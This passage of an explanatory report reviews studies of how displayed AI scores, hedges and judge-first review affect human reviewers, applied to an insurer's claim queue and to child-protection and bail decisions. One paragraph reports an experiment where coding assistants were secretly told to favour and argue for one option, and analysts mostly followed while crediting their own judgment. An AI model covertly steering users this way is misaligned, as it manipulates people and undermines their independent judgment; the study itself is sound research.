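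Loconte and colleagues also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. Participants therefore had nothing to gain by adjusting their trust to the displayed confidence. The experiment is good evidence of how people react to stated confidence, but it provides little evidence of whether they would benefit from seeing confidence levels that reflected the verdicts' accuracy.

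### What a display does to self-confidence

Participants who rated themselves better than the model moved further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). They gave these ratings after the task, so their opinion of themselves may have caused the disagreement or followed from it.

Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues among earlier findings that a model's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves. They add that people's confidence can remain aligned with the model's after the interaction ends. The loan experiment gives a faint hint of some lasting effect. Specialists working without AI were most accurate when they did so in the first block, before seeing any AI signals, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

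A change in self-confidence can do harm even if the reviewer's first reading of each claim is as good as before. For example, the reviewer who gained 2.5 points by using the score only on the half of the claims she reads less reliably would lose that gain if seeing "0.65" all day made her feel about 65% sure of everything. She could no longer tell the halves apart, so she could either ignore the score and get 70% of claims right, or follow it every time and get 65% right.

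A pilot can check for this by asking reviewers what they would decide and how sure they are, then testing whether they are still more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Their average confidence could stay at 70% even if they had lost the ability to tell the difference.

### Hedged phrases

Verbal hedges need to appear on the right cases, just as numbers do, though they seem gentler. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied hedges with a puzzle in which a person who can't see the board tells an AI which piece to place. They showed 210 participants recorded exchanges and asked whether the AI had picked the intended piece.

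With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell them from correct ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and included hedges on the wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. The revised messages greatly improved participants' judgment as well as changing how much they trusted the AI.

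But the researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged only those, which no working system could do. The improvement was also the combined effect of the hedges and the better descriptions. In another condition, the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong placements only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55). Participants heeded these hedges but made no better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

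Every claim in an escalation queue is uncertain, so an insurer that labels them all "probably valid, but please check" tells reviewers little more than that the claims were escalated. The wording would help only if it varied within the queue and tracked the model's actual accuracy there. If the scores are calibrated, that accuracy ranges only from 50% to 65%, and reviewers probably wouldn't interpret the difference between "slightly more likely valid" and "probably valid" as the designer intended.

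### Borderline mammograms and a borrowed threshold

In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. They first read the mammograms without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool showed a score from 0 to 100 and marks on suspicious areas, and the radiologists also saw a positive or negative result based on a threshold of 40. Because they saw all three together, the study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks or the result.

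Almost all the changed decisions were on borderline images. The first reader dropped the flag on 64 of the 215 images they had flagged and rated 3 out of 5 for suspicion, and the second on 97 of 201. Readers dropped far fewer flags on images rated 4 or 5. The first reader was right to drop the flag in 61% of the borderline cases and the second in 70%. Readers dropped flags more often for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than for specks of calcium.

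After the radiologists had discussed the flagged images, sensitivity was 81% without AI and 75% with it, while specificity was 67% without AI and 86% with it. With AI, they missed 23 more cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They therefore made more correct decisions with the tool, but anyone who considers a missed cancer more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary recall would prefer the decisions made without it. They also took 13 seconds per image with AI instead of 21, which may be because they checked less or because they had seen the images before.

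The threshold of 40 came from ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer and a negative result is strongly reassuring. In this set, the tool was negative for 118 women with cancer and 364 healthy women, so 24% of its negative results were wrong. The radiologists hadn't been told how common cancer was in the set, and the tool displayed "negative" the same way it would in ordinary screening.

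A calibrated score is less affected by such a change in the mix of cases. If 60% of claims scored 0.60 are valid, that remains true after the insurer removes the claims with other scores. But the insurer has to know that the score is calibrated at 0.60 in particular.

### When the model is sure and wrong

In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues asked 54 online workers to sort customers' questions into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". Some workers had no help. The others saw suggested categories with confidence percentages from either a weaker model, which was right 44% of the time, or a stronger one, which was right 59% of the time. The weaker model more often showed very high confidence, including when it was wrong, but this misleading confidence seemed to do little damage.

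Workers were right 72% of the time alone, 79% with the weaker model and 78% with the stronger one. They followed 11% of the weaker model's wrong suggestions and 26% of the stronger model's. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's confident mistakes made workers suspicious of it, while the stronger model's more reasonable confidence percentages led them to trust it even when it was wrong.

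The reported rates imply that workers accepted close to 90% of the correct suggestions from either model. If workers had been generally suspicious of the weaker model, they should have rejected more of its correct suggestions too. Its mistakes may instead have been easier to spot, since the questions the stronger model got wrong were probably harder. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differed in both accuracy and confidence.

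An escalation queue is closer to the stronger model's situation. Its scores look modest and believable, and wrong answers about its claims are hard to recognise.

### A displayed 0.6 when the true rate is 0.5

Suppose the insurer's screen gives each of 100 claims a 0.60 chance of being valid, and the reviewer's own reading of them is right 58% of the time. If she believes the score and combines it correctly with her reading, she pays all 100, because the score is slightly stronger evidence than a contrary reading. If 60 of the claims are valid, she gets 60 right, 2 more than she would have without the score. If only 50 are valid, the score is 10 points too high and she gets 50 right, 8 fewer than she would have without it.

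A reviewer who is right 70% of the time would make the same yes-or-no decisions with either number, but she would be wrong about how sure to be. When she judges a claim invalid, the displayed 0.60 would lead her to estimate a 39% chance that it is valid, when the true chance is 30%. If refusing a valid claim is twice as bad as paying an invalid one, she should pay only when the chance of validity is above one third, so the false score would lead her to pay claims that she should refuse.

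Errors of this size are plausible. In the puzzle study, one model assigned its own moves an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% of them were correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 points to 15 when the model was asked separately how likely each piece was, but 15 points is still half the width of the insurer's escalation band.

A calibration check on all 10,000 claims could miss the insurer's problem. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated outside the band, while in the queue 750 claims show 0.60 and 750 show 0.40, and half of each group are valid. The average error over all claims is only 1.5 points. The expected number of valid claims in the queue, based on the scores, is also correct at 750 of 1,500. To see that the score contains no information about these claims, the insurer has to check the claims at 0.40 and 0.60 separately.

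Such a check needs about 200 claims with scores close to 0.60 to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from one of 50%. If scores are spread evenly over the band, the insurer receives about 250 claims scored between 0.575 and 0.625 each month. One month's queue would be enough, as long as the true answers don't come from reviewers who saw the score.

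## Experiments on judging first and seeing the score second

Judge-first review changes when the reviewer sees the score, whereas the displays compared so far differ mainly in what they show. The reviewer opens the traveller's claim and sees only the form, the policy and the doctor's letter. She makes whatever checks seem necessary, then records an answer, such as "invalid", and how sure she is, such as 70%. The software locks that entry and reveals the score of 0.62. She then keeps or changes her answer and gives a reason.

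The insurer should ask for a reason whether she changes her answer or keeps it. If she has to write one only when she changes her answer, keeping it is easier, just as a form that asks for a reason only when she overrules the model makes it easier to agree.

### What the delay is meant to protect

The score can't influence a judgment that the reviewer has already recorded. Delaying the score is also meant to keep her from skipping checks. In the earlier example, a reviewer who would otherwise have phoned the doctor's surgery about every claim skipped the call whenever the score matched her own judgment, and her accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5%.

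Judge-first review keeps her at 100% if she makes her phone calls before recording an answer. But she knows the score is coming, and if she enters a quick guess and waits to see whether the score contradicts it before calling, she is back at 89.5%. The insurer would have to require her to check first, which is hard to enforce.

Forensic laboratories have an established procedure of this kind, called sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst records her interpretation of the crime-scene sample before she sees the suspect's profile. Otherwise the profile might lead her to read a faint signal as a match. Later versions apply the same order to fingerprints and other comparisons, and require examiners to document any change to their first interpretation.

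The case for sequential unmasking rests mainly on experiments in which outside information, such as news of a confession, changed examiners' conclusions about the same material. Those experiments are good evidence that such information can bias examiners, but they don't measure how many errors the procedure prevents. The parallel with a claims queue is also loose, because an analyst eventually has to see the suspect's profile to compare it, while the insurer could leave the score out.

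### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters if reviewers see AI output before or after making their own judgment. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence value for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional reading.

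Participants who saw the output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first (p = 0.04). The output's influence was clearest around the 60% mark, where two findings could have almost the same confidence value but only one had a triangle.

| Share of findings reported as present | AI confidence 55–59% | AI confidence 60–65% |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown at once | 20% | 48% |
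| Judged first | 25% | 40% |

The judge-first group rarely revised a reading, so most of its 15-point jump must come from the X-rays themselves. The other group's jump was 28 points, and the extra 13 points are a fair estimate of the triangle's effect. An insurer that shows "refuse" at 0.49 and "pay" at 0.51 would create the same kind of jump in the middle of its queue.

Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's output at once and 90% when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy is an insensitive measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues also separately analyzed the findings on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was right about these, the group that saw its output at once was 96% accurate and the judge-first group 94%.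 When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

If those gaps are real, the two orders do equally well when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. At the 57.5% accuracy of the insurer's recommendations, judging first would do better by about half a point. With 19 radiologists, the gaps are too uncertain for more than this rough comparison.

Anchoring was weaker for critical findings, meaning those that needed immediate care. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 76% of the flagged findings that were not critical, against 65% for the judge-first group. For flagged findings that were critical, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings, though the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results.

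Judging first did not appear to take longer. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, though the margin of error on the difference was more than a minute. The judge-first group often looked only briefly at the AI's output, which helps explain why the second step added so little time.

### Correct first answers that did not last

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were much more willing to change their judgments. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, then gave their own judgment. The other group did these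 two steps in the reverse order.

| Third case, with the AI wrong | Own judgment correct | Correct with the AI's assessment on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Saw the AI first | 36.8% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were at first right much more often than the other group, but they lost most of this advantage after seeing the AI's assessment. Of these 74 people, 49 were right before they saw it and 32 were right afterwards. Their remaining lead of 9 points could be chance (p = 0.26). Comparing each group's last answer instead reduces the lead to 6.4 points (43.2% to 36.8%).

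Only 10 of the 74 ended with the AI's verdict, while 32 settled on "medium". That looks like a compromise between strong testimony and an adviser of unknown quality, and it may have been a sensible one. A claims reviewer who has to choose between "pay" and "refuse" has no middle option, so the experiment doesn't show which she would choose.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI assessment was wrong in three of the cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, judgments made before seeing a wrong assessment were 9 or 10 points closer to the correct end than judgments made after seeing it. With the assessment on screen, 31.3% of the participants who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three of these cases right, so judging first again made no detectable difference to the assisted answers.

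People who judge before seeing the AI's assessment also lack its help when it is right. In the first experiment, the AI was right on two cases, and 35.1% of people who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. The second experiment found no clear difference of this kind.

Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person settle any disagreements. This would add a lot of work to an escalation queue. If the reviewer is right on 70% of claims, the AI's recommendation is right on 57.5%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 47% of claims, or about 700 a month. The first reviewer would be right on 63% of those, so the third opinion would mostly confirm the first reviewer's decision.

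### How often people switch, and in which direction

Two further studies had everyone judge first. They can't compare the two orders, but they show what happens when the model's answer arrives.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave an answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations (57%), almost exactly the accuracy of the insurer's recommendations.

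Where the AI was right, average accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. Where it was wrong, average accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, and it fell more among students (9.6 percentage points) than among qualified radiographers (4.3). These are net changes, so switches to right answers and switches to wrong answers partly cancel out. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 33% of responses, and qualified radiographers said so in 19%.

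The result looks encouraging for a weak model, partly because participants working unaided did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right. They still erred on more than a third of the examinations the AI got wrong, but their errors overlapped with the AI's somewhat less than unrelated errors would have. However, participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their last after seeing every image in the examination, so some of the gain may come from the extra images and not from the AI.

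In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 online workers classified short political news items as left, centre or right. They then saw GPT-4o's label and explanation for each item and classified it again. The reference answer was the publisher's leaning as rated by the website AllSides, which a careful reader could dispute for any single item. Participants changed 51 of their 372 judgments.

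| | Switched to the reference label | Switched away from it | Switched between two other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matched the reference (184 judgments) | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| AI differed from it (188 judgments) | 3 | 18 | 11 |

In total, participants switched towards the reference label 19 times and away from it 19 times. The rule $c(a-h)$ predicts roughly this. The AI matched the reference on 49% of judgments ($a$) and participants' first answers matched it on 47% ($h$), so following the AI at a steady rate would barely change how often participants matched the reference.

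Participants' confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and the increase was almost the same whether or not the AI matched the reference. An insurer that wants to know which decisions are unreliable is probably safer using the confidence recorded before the score appears.

The second classification took an average of 81 seconds with a one-sentence explanation and 97 seconds with a three-point one, including the time to write a short comment on the AI's prediction. If the insurer's reviewers took as long on their second look, 1,500 claims a month would add 34 to 40 hours of work. The veterinary radiologists avoided this extra time largely because they gave the AI little attention.

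Participants were much more likely to switch to the AI's label when it came with a long explanation. When the label differed from their first answer, they switched in 10 of 68 cases with the short explanation and 32 of 76 with the long one. The two versions sometimes gave different labels for the same item, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those items.

An AI that argues its case in conversation may be even more persuasive. In 2026, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported on an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin in which 50 analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts had to make four choices of method. For each choice, the researchers had secretly told each analyst's assistant to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random, and to argue for it without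 distorting the data.

According to Mediafax, the analysts followed the assistant's preference in 86% of these choices, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. Some analysts had stated a preference before the assistant argued for either option. They changed their choice in 60% of cases when it favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. About half of the analysts who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the assistant's.

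Both options were defensible, so switching wasn't an error. The analysts had also only mentioned their preferences while working, which is less of a commitment than entering them in a locked form. Even so, stating an opinion first did little to stop them from changing it. The table compares this result with the others and shows how each switching rate would affect a reviewer who is right 70% of the time and receives recommendations that are right 57.5% of the time.

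| What people saw after their first judgment | Changed their answer when the AI disagreed | Effect on the insurer's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence value and flag (Fogliato and colleagues) | 5% | less than 1 point lost |
| Label and one-sentence explanation (Wang and colleagues) | 15% | about 2 points lost |
| Label and three-point explanation (Wang and colleagues) | 42% | about 5 points lost |
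| Arguments from an AI assistant (reported by Mediafax) | 60% | about 7.5 points lost |

The last column assumes that she switches as readily when the model is wrong as when it is right. Only the two middle rows come from the same experiment, and veterinary radiologists reading X-rays differ from online workers reading news in many other ways. The order of the rows still suggests that an insurer using judge-first review should try revealing the score alone before it considers adding the model's reasons.

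### Holding on to a first answer

The veterinary radiologists had the opposite problem. The judge-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 readings, even though the AI tool was right on 94% of findings, more than either group of radiologists. The judge-first group found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues think reopening a finished reading takes mental effort, and they cite earlier research on how hard people find it to reverse a decision.

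Radiologists who judged first were also less cautious when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for radiologists who had seen the AI's output from the start. The numbers are small, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But a reviewer who has already made up her mind may dismiss a contrary score instead of taking it as a reason to look again.

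In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this stubbornness is a form of anchoring, with a person's own first answer as the anchor. They had 108 researchers each review an invented computer science paper. Half saw an animated chart that showed a strong result. The others saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the result looked weak. After this second group scored the paper, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

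| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | After the correction | Proper chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the proper chart all along (p = 0.61 for both measures), though a study of this size could have missed modest anchoring. Reviewers with low confidence in their own assessment ended about half a point lower overall than their counterparts in the other group, but each group had only 13 such reviewers.

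The experiment applies only partly to judge-first review. Its reviewers learned a fact about the paper that made their first score out of date, and nobody could blame them for the frozen chart. The equivalent for the insurer would be a doctor's letter whose second page had failed to load. A model score of 0.62 is instead a second assessment of a file that the insurer's reviewer has already read in full, and changing her answer because of it means admitting that she may have misread something.

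An experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, is closer to this. Reviewers saw scores attributed to other, fictitious reviewers, and 47% updated their own. Together, the two results suggest that people can revise a judgment they have recorded, and that the radiologists' 5% is partly due to their view of the tool or the way it interrupted their work.

Inside the escalation band, ignoring the score usually reduces accuracy only slightly, as the earlier calculations showed. Sticking to a first judgment matters more when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If refusing a valid claim is twice as bad as paying an invalid one, a score of 0.65 should lead the reviewer to change a recorded "refuse" to "pay", even though she still thinks the claim is probably invalid. She is more likely to make that change if she had to record a probability than if she had to record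 only a verdict.

### The first judgment and the final one

Having the reviewer judge a case before she sees the model's score almost guarantees that the score doesn't influence her first judgment. The insurer keeps that benefit even if she later changes her mind, for instance because it can use her recorded first answer as a label unaffected by the score. The protection is weaker if she reads the case less carefully the first time because she knows a score is coming.

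Judging first doesn't reliably protect the final judgment. The veterinary radiologists kept their own readings because they mostly ignored the AI, while many of the people judging defendants gave up correct answers as soon as they saw a wrong one. In both experiments, final accuracy didn't clearly differ between people who judged first and people who saw the AI's output first. A reviewer who is reluctant to revise her judgment is less likely to follow either bad or good advice, and judging first doesn't help her tell them apart.

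The insurer could extend the protection with a rule about revisions. The reviewer's first answer would stand unless she pointed to something she had missed in the file or made a further check that settled the matter. The score would then prompt a second look but not count as evidence. Such a prompt can help a lot when a decisive check is available. In the earlier example, a reviewer who phoned the surgery only when the score contradicted her got 89.5% of cases right, up from 70%. None of these experiments tested such a rule, however, and with disagreements on nearly half the queue, it would mean several hundred phone calls a month.

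## Evidence from services in operation

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few sessions, and mistakes in them hurt nobody. The insurer's reviewers would use their screen for years, on claims that matter to the people who made them. Studies in working services are closer to those conditions. Most of the useful ones come from American child-protection agencies, where staff decide which referrals (calls alleging abuse or neglect) to investigate.

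Several of these agencies give staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. The model uses records of the family's past but not the new allegation, which only the staff can read.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its tool in August 2016. Call workers saw the highest score for any child on the referral. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

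A fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as an accidental experiment. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. The errors and the visibility of the score were not randomized, and most of the errors were small.

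The workers took notice of the tool. They investigated 58% of the referrals that deserved the mandatory label before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. They also treated wrong scores differently from right ones, investigating 57% of the referrals that carried the label by mistake, compared with 66% of all referrals that carried it.

Reviewers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among referrals shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Reviewers investigated referrals that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

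The workers did much better than people in the experiments with planted errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still open the county's records, which kept the history that the fault had erased. The workers had also done the job for years without a score. Some distrust may have helped too. In the county's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72% of call screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said this happened a moderate amount of the time.

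The study can't rule out that wrong scores had some influence. The 57% is above the county's overall investigation rate of about 45%, but many of the wrongly labelled families were probably close to the threshold, so it's unclear how much the wrong label raised the rate.

The recalculated scores are also a slightly flawed benchmark, because the records had since changed. An investigation can turn up new facts, such as a different perpetrator, which could raise the recalculated score. Some referrals may therefore look underestimated because workers investigated them, rather than the reverse. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

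### Who sees the score in Allegheny County

Under Allegheny County's published rules, call screeners and their supervisors can see the score, but the investigator who visits the family and any later caseworkers never do (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The rules are meant to keep the score from affecting the final assessment of maltreatment, or the decision to open a case or remove a child. The Associated Press (2017) had earlier reported that the county withheld the score from investigators to avoid biasing them.

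Hiding scores from investigators also makes the tool easier to evaluate. After the county introduced it, a larger share of investigated families needed further help. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes this to a real change in which families the screeners selected, since the investigators who opened cases didn't know the scores. If they had seen a high score, such as 19, they might have opened more cases because of it.

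The insurer could do the same by showing the reviewer the score of 0.62 but hiding it from a specialist who investigates suspicious letters. The specialist's finding would then be an independent check on both the reviewer and the score.

Even the screeners don't always see the score. If it is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead. If it is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the screen shows "low-risk protocol". These labels set a default decision to investigate or not, though supervisors regularly override it. Allegheny therefore shows exact scores mainly on referrals without a default, which roughly correspond to the insurer's escalation band. In Agarwal and colleagues' example of strong effort crowd-out, the reverse was the better design.

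The defaults may put some pressure on staff. The county's summary cites interviews from 2022 in which some screeners said they felt pushed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Similarly, the online workers who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected an AI's suggestion rejected fewer suggestions.

Rittenhouse (2026) used the tool's introduction, again without randomization, to study its effect on racial disparities, and found that the gaps between Black and white children narrowed in investigations and removals from home. The county's summary, which draws on a 2023 version of this research, reports that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals was 10.6 percentage points before the tool and 1.8 after it. Investigators and caseworkers did not see the score, so they can't have narrowed the gap in removals by reacting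 to it. That gap more likely narrowed because of the screeners' choice of which families to investigate.

### A randomized trial that followed the children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomized which households' scores social workers could see in a Colorado county. Over 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers discussed referrals involving 4,681 children. A team member could look up the score for some households and read it aloud, while the same software showed no score for the rest. Families reported again stayed in their original group. Teams didn't have to use the score, but their notes recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

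The researchers then used hospital records to see what happened to the children.

| | Score hidden | Score available |
|---|---|---|
| Later injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the whole sample for later harm | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6.0% | 11.1% |

An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The 21% fall in injury admissions is less certain (p = 0.068), and its margin of error runs from about 7 fewer admissions per 100 children to no reduction. The second row of the table covers fewer than 50 children, and the researchers hadn't registered that comparison in advance. Still, hospital visits are a far better measure of success than the agency's own decisions, because the score could influence those decisions directly.

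The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones, and the investigation rate was almost the same at every score in both groups. When the score was available to the teams, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators, who had no access to the score, found injuries nearly twice as often.

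Grimon and Mills examined the teams' notes to learn how a score could improve decisions if nobody followed it. With the score available, teams were more likely to mention siblings or custody (by 4.1 percentage points) and to use words such as "new" and "prior" (by 4.3 points). The researchers suggest that a quick summary of a long history left the team free to concentrate on what had changed in the family. They can't rule out that any number, right or wrong, would have been a useful reminder to consider the history.

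The score may have changed where the teams directed their effort, as it did for the insurer's reviewer who phoned the surgery only when the score contradicted her judgement.

Nearly all the benefit came from difficult referrals, which seems to be the result most relevant to escalation. In 52% of cases, the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". Access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations in these cases and made no difference in the others.

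But the uncertainty about these families was the team's, not the model's. The benefits also appeared greatest for children in the top fifth of scores. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%, so the score could be very informative when the team was unsure. In the insurer's queue, by contrast, the highest score is less than twice the lowest.

The trial also doesn't show whether giving reviewers reasons for the score would have helped. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers had planned to test a screen that also showed which features had raised or lowered the score, but they dropped it because it wasn't feasible for the partner organization.

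### Middling scores and red labels

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined what teams said when a score came up. They analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or not.

Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model relied too heavily on old history and lacked context. The researchers found only two decisions that workers changed because of a score, and both scores were high. The transcripts wouldn't show any influence that workers didn't mention. Still, the teams' disregard for middle scores is consistent with the flat middle of the accuracy curve from the fact-checking experiment.

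The larger trial that these transcripts come from provided little evidence about children's outcomes. Grimon and Mills note that COVID-19 disrupted the trial and that, because it randomized teams by day, a family reported twice could change groups.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

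Supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams didn't investigate more high-scoring families. But the Colorado teams were choosing which families to investigate, while supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny in Northampton, where the score also affected placements and services. Allegheny deliberately hides the score from staff who make decisions like those in Northampton. The Northampton results are a reason to question that rule, though an increase in placements isn't a benefit in itself. The fall in later referrals is better evidence, but some of it could reflect children no longer living in the home that people had been reporting.

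In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where the software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time.

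This is weak evidence. Score visibility wasn't randomized, and after the tool was introduced, teams investigated 48% of morning referrals and 37% of afternoon ones, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. The paper describes a comparison of the two sessions before and after the tool's introduction, but it also reports that unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate them throughout the period. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Allegheny tool and its Colorado successors.

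The same study's result about colour is more convincing. The screen showed each score in one of five coloured categories, so two families with nearly identical risk could appear in different colours. Teams investigated families just above the line between orange and red more often than those just below it, and were more likely to choose the more formal kind of investigation. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced investigations. The veterinary radiologists reacted to their red triangle much as these teams reacted to red scores.

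### A judge with and without a risk assessment

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports an experiment in which a judge received a pretrial risk assessment in randomly chosen cases when deciding whether to require cash bail (money a defendant must put up to go free before trial). The assessment's recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, made the decisions worse.

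Accuracy is hard to measure here because the right answer often can't be observed. If the judge releases someone without bail, the court learns whether that person commits an offence before trial, but if the judge demands bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it.

Randomization solves part of this problem. Suppose two randomly formed groups each contain 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700 people without bail, and 100 of them reoffend. With it, the judge releases 720, and 105 reoffend. The assessment has led to 5 more mistaken releases, but also to 615 successful releases instead of 600. Because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend if released, 15 fewer such people must have faced unnecessary bail in the group with the assessment. Total mistakes have therefore fallen by 10, although nobody knows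 how many unnecessary bail decisions either group had.

The insurer could use the same method to test its score without investigating the claims it refuses. It would randomly show or hide the score and audit only the claims that reviewers paid. But one month's queue would be too small. With 750 claims in each group and half of them valid, the number of valid claims would typically differ between the groups by about 19 by chance. That equals 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, which is as large as most of the effects the insurer would be looking for.

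The comparison with a model acting alone is harder because the model might release people for whom the judge demanded bail in both groups. No record shows how those people would have behaved, so researchers can calculate only a range of possible error rates.

The trial also covers very few decision makers. Grimon and Mills point out that a 2023 paper by Imai and colleagues on this line of work evaluated only one judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges elsewhere vary widely in how often they follow risk tools, so another judge could have gained or lost accuracy. But Dyevre's (2026) review of the wider literature, in *Man and Machine*, reaches a similar conclusion, that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

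Judges may also accept some wrong recommendations more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly harsh ones. The volunteers who judged whether statements were true were similarly reluctant to accept an AI's accusation of lying. The Allegheny call workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low, perhaps because they most fear missing a case of abuse.

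### From whole caseloads to uncertain cases

The services showed scores on nearly every case they handled (92.5% of referrals in Allegheny), so an average effect across the caseload is weak evidence about the cases a model would escalate. The breakdowns by score are more useful, and they mostly agree with the fact-checking experiment, where the benefit of showing scores came from statements the model was confident about. Northampton's supervisors responded to the highest scores, the western county's teams to the lowest, and Douglas County's teams to both.

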